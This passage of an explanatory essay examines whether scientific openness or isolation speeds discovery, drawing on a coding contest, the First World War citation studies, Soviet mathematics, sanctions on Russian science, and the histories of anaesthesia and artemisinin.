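People contributed less in the open group. Thirty-three of them submitted programs, compared with 46 in the secret group, and they submitted three each rather than seven. They also reported working an average of 10 hours rather than 14, although only 60 per cent of contestants answered that question. This fits the argument from incentives, that people do less research when others can use it freely. But the prizes for the best programs were also smaller in the open group, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being copied from the effect of sharing the money.

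Openness also reduced the variety of approaches people tried. Three experts classified every program by which of ten basic techniques it used, and counted each combination as a different approach. The open group tried 30 per cent fewer approaches than the secret group and concentrated more of its submissions on a few of them. Nearly all competitors in the open group read other people's code, about 34 programs each.

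Despite all this, the open group produced by far the best program. Its members found a promising approach early and improved on each other's versions of it, while many people in the secret group worked on approaches that had no chance of winning. In an earlier working paper, *Cumulative Innovation & Open Disclosure of Intermediate Results* (2013), Boudreau and Lakhani reported that openness raised average performance. But the gain was concentrated among the best contestants, and the median score was slightly lower in the open group than in the secret one.

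These results are consistent with Zollman's, because the contest removed the danger he was worried about. The automated test scored every program accurately, so a good approach couldn't look bad through an unlucky trial. It could still look bad if someone programmed it badly, but anyone could read the code and see why. Contestants also had earlier work to build on, because researchers had been working on this kind of problem since the early days of gene sequencing. Innovation Growth Lab's summary of the study suggested that early sharing is probably more useful when an effective solution already exists, and that waiting until the end could work better when none does.

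Boudreau and Lakhani warned against concluding that openness generally gives better results. They ran each rule only once, because they wanted groups large enough for people to decide freely whether to take part. A single brilliant early submission could have raised the whole open group's scores. The mixed group's results are somewhat reassuring, because they fell between those of the other two groups on participation, number of approaches and best score.

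Even the secret group was not completely isolated. Its members could see each other's scores and rankings throughout, so a contestant with 40 points knew that somebody had scored 70. It helps to know that something can be done, as the laser builders told Collins.

### Partly connected groups and isolated ones

Other experiments have varied who can see whose work, with mixed results. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Mason, Jones and Goldstone, who had groups of people search for high-scoring solutions. Less connected groups seemed to do better when the search was difficult. But *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) found that well-connected groups did better even on a problem that should have favoured less connected ones. Connection affects real people less consistently than simulated ones, perhaps because real people don't all copy the best solution they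 can see.

In *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) had groups of players mix ingredients to make a virtual medicine. The best recipes required combining discoveries from two separate lines of development. Fully connected groups tended to follow one line together, while partly connected groups were more likely to develop both and then combine them. A group whose members never communicated could also have explored both lines, but nobody could have combined them without discovering both alone.

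Zollman's model shows a similar difference between sharing little and sharing nothing. Suppose six scientists see only their own results. About half will start out wrongly thinking that the new treatment is worse, so they will never test it or hear from anyone who has. Some of the others will give up on it after unlucky results. For a scientist who starts with confidence p that the new treatment is better, the chance of ever giving up is at most (1 − p) ÷ p. This bound averages about 39 per cent across everyone who starts above one half. Between 31 and 50 per cent of isolated scientists will therefore settle on the better treatment.

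If six researchers work in isolation, the chance that at least one finds the right treatment is at least 89 per cent, but the chance that all six do is below 2 per cent. Isolation helps an idea survive somewhere, but it leaves most researchers, and their patients, with the wrong treatment. A ring, in which each researcher shares results with two neighbours, has only six of the fifteen possible links, and that is enough for a discovery to reach everyone eventually.

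In some extensions of Zollman's model, a small group that reads everyone else's results but withholds its own is more likely to be right than the others are. Because the others have less evidence, they spend longer testing options that look unpromising, and the secretive group learns from those tests too.

Researchers can also work apart for a limited time. The Event Horizon Telescope, a collaboration that links radio telescopes around the world, had four teams turn its data into images of a black hole. The teams used different methods and did not communicate until they were ready to compare images. Because no team had influenced another, the similarity of their images was good evidence that the features they showed were real. The teams could only get this evidence by comparing their results.

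## What happened when scientists were cut off from colleagues abroad?

War and politics have several times largely cut a country's scientists off from foreign research for years, which nobody could do as a deliberate experiment. Economists treat these episodes as *natural experiments*, in which an event outside their control changes conditions for some people and not others, so the two groups can be compared. The most detailed evidence comes from the First World War.

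### Late journals and cancelled conferences

Before 1914, scientists in Germany had won more than 40 per cent of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. The First World War then split most of the scientific world between the Allies, including Britain, France and later the United States, and the Central Powers, led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals, 14 of them Nobel laureates in science, signed a manifesto supporting their army's actions in Belgium. After the war, Allied scientists responded by organising a boycott that kept scientists from the former Central Powers out of international associations and many conferences until 1926.

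Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured what this did to research. To see how fast journals travelled, they collected the date stamps that Harvard's librarians put on each issue when it arrived. A German journal of analytical chemistry took about 26 days to arrive before the war, about 500 days in 1917, and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. Britain's *Nature* took 10 days before the war and 27 during it. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918. Organisers excluded Germans from every congress in 1919, and from about half in 1924 and 1925.

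American scientists were never completely cut off from German work. It reached Harvard late, and smaller libraries probably waited longer. But for several years, American scientists had no chance to meet their German colleagues.

### Ignorance or refusal?

Iaria and colleagues gathered papers from 160 leading journals. For each paper, they calculated what share of its references to research from the previous five years came from the author's own country, from foreign countries in the same camp, and from the opposing camp. After 1914, the share from the opposing camp fell by 0.22 relative to the home share, which they describe as a decline of about 85 per cent.

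This figure is easy to misread because it also includes any rise in citations to home research. Suppose authors took 26 per cent of their references from the opposing camp before the war and 13 per cent afterwards, while the home share rose by nine percentage points. The gap between the two shares would have changed by 22 points, or 85 per cent of the original 26, even though the enemy share had only halved. By the same measure, citations to the top 1 per cent of enemy papers fell by 131 per cent, whereas a share alone can't fall by more than 100 per cent. The drop was still very large, but scientists in neutral countries went on citing research from both camps as they had before.

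Most scientists who didn't cite new enemy research during the war had probably just not seen it. To test whether they were refusing to cite it out of hostility, Iaria and colleagues looked at citations to papers published before the war, which both sides had already had a chance to read. An author who left out German papers from hostility would presumably have left out the old ones too, but citations to foreign prewar papers didn't fall after 1914. The results also hardly changed when the analysis excluded chemists, whom the other side resented most because of their work on poison gas.

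The test doesn't completely rule out a refusal to cite. An author may reluctantly cite an established prewar result because they need it, and leave out a new paper because it's easier to omit. But when a journal arrives more than a year late, the simpler explanation is that the author didn't know about the new paper.

Research in the two camps also became less similar. Iaria and colleagues measured this with a program that can match titles on related subjects even if they have no words in common. Papers' similarity to those from the other camp fell by almost half a standard deviation relative to their similarity to papers from home. This could have been good for science, since in Zollman's simulations, groups that share less can do better because they continue to pursue more approaches. Whether it was depends on what the separated scientists produced.

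### Biochemists and biologists

Every scientist in the warring countries lost access to some foreign research, but some had depended on it much more than others. German scientists led the world in biochemistry, whereas American and British scientists had made many of the important discoveries in biology. Before the war, the most-cited research that American scientists in the two fields drew on came from different places:

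| Where the top research they cited came from | US biochemists | US biologists |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing camp (mainly Germany) | 32% | 6% |
| Other Allied countries (mainly Britain) | 12% | 27% |
| United States | 56% | 67% |

American biochemists relied more on foreign research than American biologists did, so if access to it matters, their output should have fallen more after 1914. Iaria and colleagues made this kind of comparison across 8,734 university scientists in many fields and countries. Their estimates imply that the biochemists' output fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'. Physicists in Italy had relied on research from the opposing side in the war more than almost any other group, and the estimates imply that their output fell by 55 per cent relative to a field that used only top research from home.

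The losses came mostly from delayed access to a small number of papers. Iaria and colleagues ranked papers by their citations to date. Reliance on the opposing camp's top 1 per cent of papers led to losses at least twice as large as reliance on its top 3 or 5 per cent. Late delivery of an average foreign paper apparently did much less harm.

The work declined in quality as well as quantity. Scientists in fields that depended on the other camp became less likely to write a paper that led to a Nobel nomination. For a field like American biochemistry, the estimated drop was as large as the prewar chance of writing such a paper, but this estimate rests on a small number of people because few scientists are nominated. Scientists in these fields also introduced fewer new scientific words, such as "magnetron" or "electroencephalogram", and fewer words that later appeared in American patents. The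 more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the less productive half, but a smaller share of what they had published before the war.

Iaria and colleagues tested whether the war could explain these losses in other ways, since professors lost students to the army and some worked on weapons. The losses remained when they compared fields within the same camp, allowed for deaths in each country, or left out chemists. They also checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research hadn't died at an unusual rate. These scientists had been improving relative to the others before 1914, so they weren't already in decline.

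Scientists who relied on foreign research from their own camp seemed to lose about half as much as those who relied on the enemy's, but in most versions of the main analysis the difference could have been due to chance. That makes it hard to tell how much of the damage came from the split between the camps and how much from a wider disruption of foreign contact. Either way, scientists who depended on work from abroad did worse than those who didn't.

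### How much did science as a whole lose?

The 30 per cent figure describes how one group changed compared with another, so it doesn't mean that science, or even biochemistry, shrank by 30 per cent. Very different changes in the two groups can produce the same figure.

Suppose biochemists and biologists each publish ten papers a year before the war. If biochemists then publish six and biologists nine, the biochemists have lost three papers relative to the biologists, and total output has fallen from 20 to 15. If biochemists publish nine and biologists twelve, the relative loss is again three, but total output has risen to 21.

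Average output in the study fell during the war and the boycott, but the method can't show how much of that shared decline came from isolation and how much from the war. It could understate the harm from isolation, because biologists also lost access to some German research, or overstate it, if biologists filled journal pages that biochemists would otherwise have used.

Scientists who had relied on the other camp had still not recovered their relative position by 1930, even though the German chemistry journal was reaching Harvard almost as quickly by 1927 as it had before the war. They may have missed training and personal contacts that back issues couldn't replace. The laser builders Collins studied also found that papers alone were not enough to build a working laser.

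### Soviet mathematics behind barriers

Soviet mathematicians were partly cut off from colleagues abroad for much of the twentieth century. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) describes how the government controlled who could travel, publish abroad or read foreign material. In 1936 a political campaign accused Nikolai Luzin, a prominent Moscow mathematician, of saving his best results for foreign journals. Luzin survived, but Soviet mathematicians then began to publish almost entirely in Soviet journals and in Russian. In the late 1940s the security police interrogated one professor because an American reader of his paper had written to him.

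Soviet mathematicians did excellent work despite their isolation. Andrey Kolmogorov produced major results in probability theory from the 1930s on, and his student Vladimir Arnold solved one of the famous problems that David Hilbert had set in 1900. Mathematics needs little equipment, and the Soviet Union had many mathematicians who could talk to each other. A large country can evidently keep a field at the highest level for decades with very little foreign contact.

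But Soviet mathematics was much stronger in some areas than in others. In the late 1980s, American mathematicians published about three times as many papers as Soviet mathematicians did. Yet there were 1.4 Soviet papers for every American one in integral equations, and only 0.06 in statistics. Borjas and Doran attribute much of this variation to whether a country happened to have a great mathematician in an area, whose students and their students then built it up. Without one, the area could stay weak for generations. An American panel reported in 1961 that algebraic geometry was the weakest part of Soviet mathematics, and it was still weak in the 1980s.

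The United States had gaps too. It had no one like Kolmogorov or Arnold, and American mathematicians did far less work in those two men's areas than the size of the American community would suggest. Contact might have let each side fill its gaps by learning from the other. But isolation wasn't the only cause of the Soviet gaps. The Soviet state spent little on fields that needed equipment, such as computer science, and one American mathematician with Soviet contacts thought statistics was politically dangerous there because it meant handling sensitive data.

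### What happened when the barriers came down

The Soviet collapse surprised almost everyone, so mathematicians hadn't chosen their specialities with it in mind. After 1990, Western mathematicians suddenly had access to decades of Soviet work, and more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, many to the United States.

*Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) examines how non-Soviet mathematicians used Soviet work. It compares subfields of theoretical mathematics where Soviet work had been strong with subfields where it had been weak, using papers from 1970 to 2010. Average team size rose from 1.34 to 1.78 authors in the Soviet-rich subfields and from 1.26 to 1.55 in the Soviet-poor ones, an extra increase of about 8 per cent for the Soviet-rich subfields. Mathematicians in the Soviet-rich subfields also cited Soviet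 work more and became more specialised.

Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to the time it takes to learn new knowledge. When there is suddenly more of it, each person masters a smaller part and needs a partner who knows the rest. Competition from émigrés might also have pushed mathematicians into teams, so Agrawal and colleagues repeated the comparison with journals local to Japan, where few émigrés went, and found the same pattern.

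Borjas and Doran found that Americans who worked on the same topics as the Soviets published less after 1992, wrote fewer highly successful papers, and were more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing. The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for the Americans' lost output. Students supervised by émigrés did better than other students at the same universities, but losses among students of competing American supervisors outweighed this gain. Overall, Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the Soviets' arrival had greatly increased the total amount of mathematics produced.

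### Why both findings can be true

The two studies measured different things. Larger teams and more citations to Soviet papers show that mathematicians were using Soviet knowledge, but not that they were producing more. If two mathematicians who would each have written a paper alone write one together instead, the average team size doubles and the number of papers halves.

Knowledge can also improve without a rise in the number of papers, because universities have limited posts and journals have limited pages. If a department with ten posts gives two of them to émigrés, two other mathematicians have to go elsewhere. The department may publish as many papers as before, even if the papers are better because their authors know Soviet theorems. The fall in Americans' most successful papers doesn't show whether knowledge improved, since mathematicians also compete for readers' attention.

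Borjas and Doran (2014), in *Which Peers Matter?*, set out this conflict in a simple model. When the number of mathematicians grows by a small proportion *m*, the productivity of an additional mathematician changes by roughly

- (φ − s) × m while posts and other resources stay fixed
- φ × m once resources have grown in proportion.

Here φ is the percentage by which output rises when the stock of ideas grows by 1 per cent, and s is the share of output that depends on resources such as posts and computers. Suppose the number of mathematicians rises by 10 per cent, φ is 0.2 and s is 0.4. Productivity first falls by 2 per cent, because the loss from crowding is larger than the gain from new ideas. If universities later create enough posts, productivity ends up 2 per cent above its starting level.

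They then looked at the mathematicians who stayed in the former Soviet Union after nearly a tenth of the active workforce emigrated. For each additional ten percentage points of emigration among people working on the same topics, those who stayed published about 7 per cent more, presumably because they had less competition. Losing an average co-author had no consistent effect, but the 5 per cent of mathematicians with the best co-authors published 8 per cent less for every 10 per cent of their co-authors who left.

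Scientists produced less when the First World War cut them off from colleagues abroad, but American mathematicians did not produce more when the Cold War ended. Competition for jobs may explain the difference. In 1914 scientists lost access to foreign papers and meetings, but few moved to another country, so competition for posts at home changed less. After 1990, Soviet mathematicians brought American mathematicians both new ideas and more competition. American mathematicians may also have gained less because they had built their careers without Soviet work, while American biochemists in 1914 had relied on German work.

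### Russia since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led to another sudden break. *Transformation of Science and Education in Russia under Sanctions 2022–2026* (Orlova, 2026) lists the main steps. The European Union froze payments to Russian organisations under its research programmes, and the United States stopped federal agencies from working with Russian state research institutions. About 15 major academic publishers suspended sales in Russia. The Russian Academy of Sciences estimated that the country lost access to 97.5 per cent of the world's subscription-based research, a figure that excludes preprints and free-to-read papers. Russia's security agencies also tightened their control of foreign contacts.

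Some Western institutions went further than their governments required. According to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025), a paper that opposes such measures, the German physics laboratory DESY banned its scientists from publishing with colleagues at sanctioned institutions or attending conferences where those colleagues were present. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, let its agreements with Russian institutes expire in 2024. It still works, under restrictions, with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organisation based in Russia, although Orlova calls the expiry the end of all cooperation.

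Russian scientists have replaced some of what they lost by turning to China, which provides equipment, laboratories, contracts and access to databases. By 2026, Orlova reports, the share of joint publications with Chinese colleagues had reached 22 per cent, more than with any other country. She concludes that isolation has not weakened Russia's natural sciences or technology, but has seriously damaged its social sciences and humanities, which got less help from China and the state. More than 90 per cent of leading universities' dual-degree programmes with Western Europe and the United States had closed or paused by 2023–24, most of them in economics, law and international relations.

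Her evidence on the natural sciences is mostly agreements, grants and joint programmes. These show that Russian scientists have new partners, but not how good the resulting research is. *Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding, 2026) used publication records up to 2023 and found that, among scholars who stayed in Russia, output declined in many basic and experimental subjects, including nuclear physics, plasma physics and parts of materials science. The number of scholars still publishing from Russia fell by more than 60,000 between 2021 and 2023.

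That number probably exaggerates the effect of the war. Ding followed only scholars who had already published before 2014, so people who retired left the count and no young researchers replaced them. The subject trends also cover the whole period since 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea, and Ding warns against treating the results as definitive causal effects. Still, emigration clearly jumped, and more than 5,500 of the scholars in the study left Russia for good and published from abroad in 2023 alone. In most of the countries they moved to, they became less likely to be first or last author, which usually go to the people who lead a project.

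Russian collaboration had also been moving away from the West before 2022. Among scholars who stayed, Western and Northern Europe's share of international collaboration fell from 41 per cent in 2013 to 35 per cent in 2021, then fell almost as much again in two years, to 30 per cent in 2023. Over the same decade, the share for East and South-East Asia, mainly China, rose from 5 to 13 per cent.

The change looks smaller from the European side. *Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010-2024* (2026) reports that nine EU countries' rates of collaboration with Russia were largely stable from 2021 to 2024. The clearest decline was in physics and astronomy papers involving several countries, where the rate fell from 16.9 to 14.8 per cent. Papers from large physics projects may hide some of the break, since they can appear years after the work.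 Ding left out papers with more than 100 authors, which could be one reason the two studies differ. The European estimates also varied a lot between countries.

### Equipment, ideas and audiences

Sanctions on Russia restrict goods as well as contacts, so a fall in research may not come from a lack of foreign ideas. CISRus' *Confrontation or Obscurity?* (2024) describes a survey of Russian scientists in which the most painful losses were of equipment, chemicals, software and services. Almost a quarter said the end of international cooperation hadn't affected them at all, and nearly another quarter said it had made little difference. Natural scientists, who need more materials than most, were over-represented in the survey. Scientists may also notice a lack of supplies more easily than ideas they never heard about.

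Economists don't need laboratories, so they are a better test of what happens when the main change is in contact with colleagues abroad. *The academic cost of international conflict* (Sánchez Bachiller, 2025) compares papers that Russia-based economists published before the invasion of Ukraine with other papers from the same journal issues. From 2022 the Russian papers received about 6 per cent fewer citations on average than they otherwise would have. The gap was about 13 per cent in 2023 but had closed by 2024.

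Most of the lost citations would have come from inside Russia, so a foreign boycott is unlikely to be the main explanation. Sánchez Bachiller therefore also compared Russia-based economists with similar economists elsewhere. The Russia-based group published 9.4 per cent fewer journal papers after the war began, and the drop was largest in English-language journals. Their total output, including working papers and books, did not fall. They were apparently still doing research but had more trouble getting it into journals. Because Russian economists often cite each other, fewer journal papers also meant fewer citations to their colleagues' older papers.

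These economists have lost part of their audience but so far have not written less. American biochemists fared much worse after 1914. Economists can read foreign working papers online, whereas Harvard's chemists waited more than a year for a journal. But the number of works is a poor measure of their quality, and the Russian data cover only a few years, while some of the scientists who lost touch with the other camp in 1914 were still behind 16 years later.

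## Have medical discoveries been made in isolation?

The wartime studies measured how much research large groups of scientists produced, so they don't show how a single discovery got from the person who made it to the patients who needed it. Medical historians can sometimes trace that path. Surgical anaesthesia and the malaria drug artemisinin both came, at least partly, from people who worked apart from most of their colleagues. But patients elsewhere often waited a long time to benefit from these discoveries, and secrecy was only one of the reasons.

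### A village surgeon in a secluded country

On 13 October 1804 a Japanese village doctor, Hanaoka Seishū, removed a breast tumour from a 60-year-old woman who was unconscious from a herbal drug. Other surgeons may have done something similar before, but Matsuki, in *Recent Information on Seishu Hanaoka's Achievements*, counts this as the first operation under general anaesthesia because an accurate record survives of the surgeon, patient, procedure, date and place. Japan was secluded from the rest of the world from 1639 until 1853.

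The Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists' *History of anesthesia in Japan* describes the drug as a mixture of six herbs, mainly thorn apple and aconite. Hanaoka spent about 20 years developing it. According to the American College of Surgeons' *History of anesthesia begins with ancient herbal mixtures*, he tried it on his wife and mother before giving it to patients. Historians know little else about how he arrived at the formula, because he wrote no medical books. In *The Mysterious Life of Seishu Hanaoka*, Matsuki (2005) reported repeating Hanaoka's animal experiments to try to understand how he developed the drug.

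Hanaoka still had access to foreign knowledge. He knew of Hua Tuo, a Chinese surgeon said to have used an anaesthetic some 1,600 years earlier. Hua's recipe was lost, but Hanaoka had reason to think painless surgery was possible. He had also learned European surgical techniques, which Dutch traders had brought to Japan. *Gastroenterological surgery in Japan* (Colvin, Mizushima and colleagues, 2017) describes his achievement as a combination of these techniques with Chinese herbal medicine.

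Hanaoka also had colleagues within Japan. He received letters from Sugita Genpaku and Ōtsuki Gentaku, two leading scholars of Dutch medicine (Matsuki, 2020). In 1815 Ōtsuki praised him as the best surgeon in Asia.

Hanaoka's pupils confirmed that the drug worked. *Analysis of old surgical operation records of the Drs. Ishin Fuwa* (Yamauchi and Fuwa, 1996) examines records of 95 operations from 1826 to 1871, kept by one pupil and later by his son. The two men did many operations under general anaesthesia. This shows that other people could use the method, though it was not an independent test, since the father had trained with Hanaoka.

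The method had no apparent influence on surgery abroad, and surgeons in Europe went on operating on conscious patients. Yet at least one of Hanaoka's students had a chance to tell a European doctor about it. In 1827 a young doctor called Honma Sōken joined Hanaoka's school. About two months later he went to Nagasaki to learn vaccination from Philipp Franz von Siebold, a German physician working for the Dutch. He stayed there for another two months, according to a radio talk on his life (Oikawa, 2010).

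European surgeons might not have wanted the drug itself. According to the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists, its use declined in Japan because it was complicated to prepare and patients had to swallow it, so it acted slowly and doctors had trouble controlling how deeply patients slept. But as late as 1839 the French surgeon Velpeau called painless surgery a chimera, so the news that a surgeon could remove a tumour painlessly would have been valuable even without the recipe.

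### Published hints and an unpublished success

Isolation can't explain why Velpeau and his colleagues were so pessimistic, because they could have read about promising gases. Around 1800 the English chemist Humphry Davy wrote that nitrous oxide could probably be used "with advantage during surgical operations". In the 1820s the English surgeon Hickman tested nitrous oxide and carbon dioxide on animals, then urged doctors in England and France to adopt anaesthesia. They responded with scorn, according to *Anæsthesia*, a 1926 address to the Bristol Medico-Chirurgical Society. Davy's suggestion had been in print for more than forty years before anyone acted on it successfully.

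Crawford Long, a doctor in the small town of Jefferson, Georgia, was the first person known to have operated on a patient under ether. Young people there inhaled ether at parties, and Long noticed that he and his friends got bruises without feeling any pain. On 30 March 1842 he gave ether to a young man called James Venable and cut a small tumour from his neck. Venable didn't believe the operation was over until he saw the tumour.

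Long did not publish this until December 1849. He explained why in an article quoted in *New Candidate for the Honor of the Discovery of the Application* (1850). Respected doctors were then recommending mesmerism, a form of hypnosis, for surgical pain. Long thought mesmerism worked only on the imagination, and he wanted to be sure that ether didn't work in the same way. He therefore compared operations with and without ether on the same patient. He removed three tumours from one woman in a day, using ether only for the second, and she felt pain only during the other two. He also amputated two of an enslaved boy's fingers, one with ether and one without, and the boy felt pain only during the amputation without ether.

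These were good tests, but Long had very few patients to try them on. He had only eight ether cases in four years, according to the 1926 address. He was also waiting for a major operation, and none came. A surgeon at a large hospital could have settled his doubts much sooner.

Long's isolation was partly geographical and partly his own choice. He had trained in Philadelphia, spent 18 months in New York hospitals, and taken ether with other students there, as Magruder (1917) recounts in *Crawford Williamson Long and Ether*. He therefore knew what other doctors knew about ether. He also didn't hide his own use of it, which a statement reproduced in *Long and His Discovery* calls "quite notorious" in the county, but the news didn't reach surgeons in Boston or London. When Long read about ether in a medical journal in December 1846, he decided to wait a few more months before claiming the discovery,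 and he ended up waiting three years.

Meanwhile Horace Wells, a dentist in Connecticut, had one of his own teeth pulled under nitrous oxide in December 1844, and then used the gas successfully on 12 or 15 patients. In early 1845 he demonstrated it to medical students in Boston. The patient screamed, the students hissed, and Wells soon gave up. This resembles the danger in Zollman's simulations, where one unlucky result can turn a whole community against a good treatment. Wells might have done better to show his results to a few dentists first. But his former business partner William Morton, who knew about the failure, went on looking for something better.

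### Morton's secret

Morton was a Boston dentist who wanted to profit from painless surgery. *Letter from Dr. Wm. T. G. Morton of Boston* (1847) gives his version of events. In the summer of 1846 he experimented with ether bought from a well-regarded druggist. The shop was near Morton's rooms, and he worried that the staff would guess what he was doing, so he sent a student to buy the next batch elsewhere. That batch turned out to be impure. Two students who inhaled it became so excited that one had to be held down, and Morton was discouraged.

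Morton later asked a chemist, Charles Jackson, about the different kinds of ether, speaking casually so that Jackson wouldn't realise what he was after. Jackson directed him to a pure supply at the shop Morton had been avoiding. On 30 September Morton used the ether to pull a patient's tooth painlessly.

Morton claimed that with pure ether he would have succeeded in August. He had a motive to say this, because he and Jackson were fighting over the credit and the claim placed his near-success before their conversation. But he had less reason to invent the story that he hid his purpose from a man whose advice he needed. If his account is right, secrecy delayed the discovery by several weeks.

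Morton then persuaded surgeons at Massachusetts General Hospital to try his "composition" without telling them what it was. They used it with partial success on 16 October and complete success on 17 October. In early November he offered it to the surgeon George Hayward for a leg amputation. In an account reprinted in *Surgery* (1860), Hayward recalled that he refused to use it unless he knew what it was and was confident that it was safe. Morton told him at once that it was ether. He also let Hayward tell his colleagues, provided that they kept it from the public until Morton had a patent.

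On 7 November, in front of more than 200 people, Hayward took the leg off in under two minutes, not counting the time to tie the arteries. The patient woke up and wouldn't believe the leg was off. After that, Hayward wrote, the identity of the drug "very soon became known". Henry Bigelow, another Boston doctor, published an article on the operations on 18 November, and by December surgeons were using ether in London and Paris. The following April, *Letheon* (1847), an American journal article titled with Morton's name for the drug, said doctors had adopted it faster than any other important medical advance the writer could remember.

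Ether spread quickly, in part because doctors could already buy it. Once they knew its name, they could try it themselves, and a sponge soon replaced Morton's clumsy inhaler. Using ether took much less tacit knowledge than building a laser, which the scientists Collins studied needed visits and phone calls to copy. Ether's availability and ease of use also made it hard for Morton to keep control of it. He couldn't sell surgeons a drug they didn't trust, and to earn their trust he had to tell them what it was, which let them use it without him.

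News of ether reached even secluded Japan within about four years. In 1850 the scholar Sugita Seikei translated a Dutch edition of a textbook on it, but his attempt to use ether on a patient in 1855 failed. The Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists thinks the ether was probably impure. Morton had the same problem in 1846. Japanese doctors got more practical help in 1860, when a diplomatic mission visited the United States. *Japanese Physicians*, a report from that July, describes how the mission's doctors watched Morton give ether during an operation and planned to take some home, with full directions for preparing it.

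Japan therefore learned about ether long before the rest of the world noticed Hanaoka. His work was not introduced to the International College of Surgeons until 1954. In his case, barriers to sending knowledge out of Japan seem to have mattered more than barriers to bringing it in.

### A secret search for a malaria drug

In 1967, during the Vietnam War, malaria was killing many North Vietnamese soldiers, and Ho Chi Minh asked China for help. On 23 May the Chinese government set up a secret programme, named Project 523 after the date, and ordered scientists across the country to look for treatments among modern chemicals and in traditional medicine.

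One group, led by the chemist Tu Youyou, worked through more than 2,000 herbal preparations and picked out 640 that seemed promising, according to Liao (2009), in *Discovery of Artemisinin (Qinghaosu)*. It then tested more than 380 extracts from about 200 herbs on mice with malaria. An extract of sweet wormwood (*qinghao* in Chinese) had some effect, but not reliably. A fourth-century medical handbook recommended preparing the plant without boiling it, and Tu switched to a low-temperature method. In 1971 this method, with ether as the solvent, produced an extract that worked.

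China had no facilities for trials of new drugs during the Cultural Revolution, so Tu and her colleagues took the extract themselves before giving it to patients. In 1972 they isolated the active substance, now called artemisinin. Other groups in the project turned it into stronger compounds, including oil-soluble artemether and water-soluble artesunate. Between 1974 and 1978 doctors treated 2,099 patients with extracts of the plant. Almost all recovered quickly, although the infection came back in roughly 10 to 25 per cent.

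This was much less isolated than Long's practice. White, Hien and Nosten (2015), in *A Brief History of Qinghaosu*, emphasise how many institutions took part, whereas Liao, who works at Tu's institute, gives her most of the credit. Either way, Tu had a national network to test and extend her findings. A country as large as China could therefore discover a drug and do much of the work to confirm it without outside help, although convincing the rest of the world was harder.

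### Why artemisinin took so long to spread

The World Health Organization (WHO) first clearly recommended artemisinin combinations as the standard treatment for uncomplicated falciparum malaria, the most dangerous kind, in every affected country in 2006. That was 34 years after Tu's group isolated the drug. The obstacles changed during that time:

| Period | What foreign researchers had | Main obstacles |
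|---|---|---|
| 1972–79 | Very little, then the drug's chemical structure from 1977 | Chinese secrecy, unfinished trials |
| 1979–84 | A summary of the Chinese results in English | Distrust, withheld details |
| 1984–94 | The ability to extract the drug themselves | WHO's choice of drugs, doubts about quality |
| 1994–2006 | Growing evidence from trials in several countries | Fears about toxicity, cost, reluctant donors |

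Secrecy mattered most in the first period, but it doesn't explain all seven years. Chinese researchers published the structure in Chinese in 1977, and a major international index of chemistry papers listed it that year. The large patient series ended in 1978, and the English summary came out in 1979. Foreign doctors could have started their own studies sooner if they had known about the early results, but they couldn't have read the full results much earlier than they did.

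When the summary appeared, many Western scientists didn't believe that an unknown herbal remedy could work so well. Some changed their minds at a WHO meeting in Beijing in October 1981. *Artemisinin Antimalarials* (Maude, Woodrow and White, 2010) reports that WHO representatives were very impressed and asked for plant samples and details of the extraction method. The Chinese side was reluctant to share them, and the collaboration went no further at the time.

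American army scientists then looked for the plant in the United States and found it growing in Virginia and near Washington. By 1984 they had extracted artemisinin and shown that it killed malaria parasites in the laboratory. China's refusal therefore delayed them by up to three years.

The chemistry was no longer secret after 1984, but the WHO took another 22 years to recommend the combinations everywhere. Chinese secrecy caused at most part of the delay before 1984, and that period was only 12 of the 34 years.

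White and colleagues blame much of the remaining delay on the WHO's tropical disease programme, in which the US Army had a strong influence. The programme chose to develop arteether, a compound that Chinese chemists had already made and rejected in favour of artemether. It also concentrated on oil-based injections, which the body absorbs slowly and unreliably. At first it decided not to develop the tablets and intravenous drugs that are now the main treatments.

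Because the WHO favoured the oil-based drugs, researchers tested them first in large trials of severe malaria, starting in 1991. The results weren't strong enough for the drugs to replace quinine, the older treatment. Large trials of artesunate, which doctors can inject into a vein, began only in 2003. Artesunate reduced deaths by 35 per cent compared with quinine in mostly adult patients in Asia, and a later trial found a reduction of 22.5 per cent in African children. Testing the less effective drugs first seems to have delayed better treatment for severe malaria by about a decade.

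White, Hien and Nosten had run some of the early trials and were on one side of this dispute, so they may be too hard on the WHO. Its doubts about quality had some basis, because Chinese factories did not meet international manufacturing standards, and good results in a trial don't show that the next batch will be safe. From 1990 a Swiss company, now Novartis, worked with Chinese partners to improve their factories, and the combination they produced became the most widely used in the world.

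Then in 1994 American army researchers reported that high doses of arteether and artemether caused fatal brain damage in rats and dogs. Some organisations lost interest, although nobody has reliably shown the same damage in people. Price was another obstacle, because the new combinations cost many times more than chloroquine, the standard drug. In the 1990s it became clear that malaria parasites in many countries were resistant to chloroquine. White and colleagues write that continued use of chloroquine and another failing drug killed millions of people, most of them African children.

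Some of the delay was probably unavoidable. Treating falciparum malaria with artemisinin drugs alone took a week, and the infection often came back. Researchers had to find good partner drugs before they could offer a reliable three-day course, and then test the combinations in Africa as well as Asia.

Secrecy and distrust were also partly related. Western scientists had trouble judging Chinese research because they had so little contact with the people doing it, just as Western physicists had trouble judging the Moscow group's sapphire measurements. With closer contact, the WHO might also have learned from Chinese chemists why they had rejected arteether. Isolation could therefore have kept slowing the drug's use after the research was no longer secret, but there is no good way to estimate by how many years.

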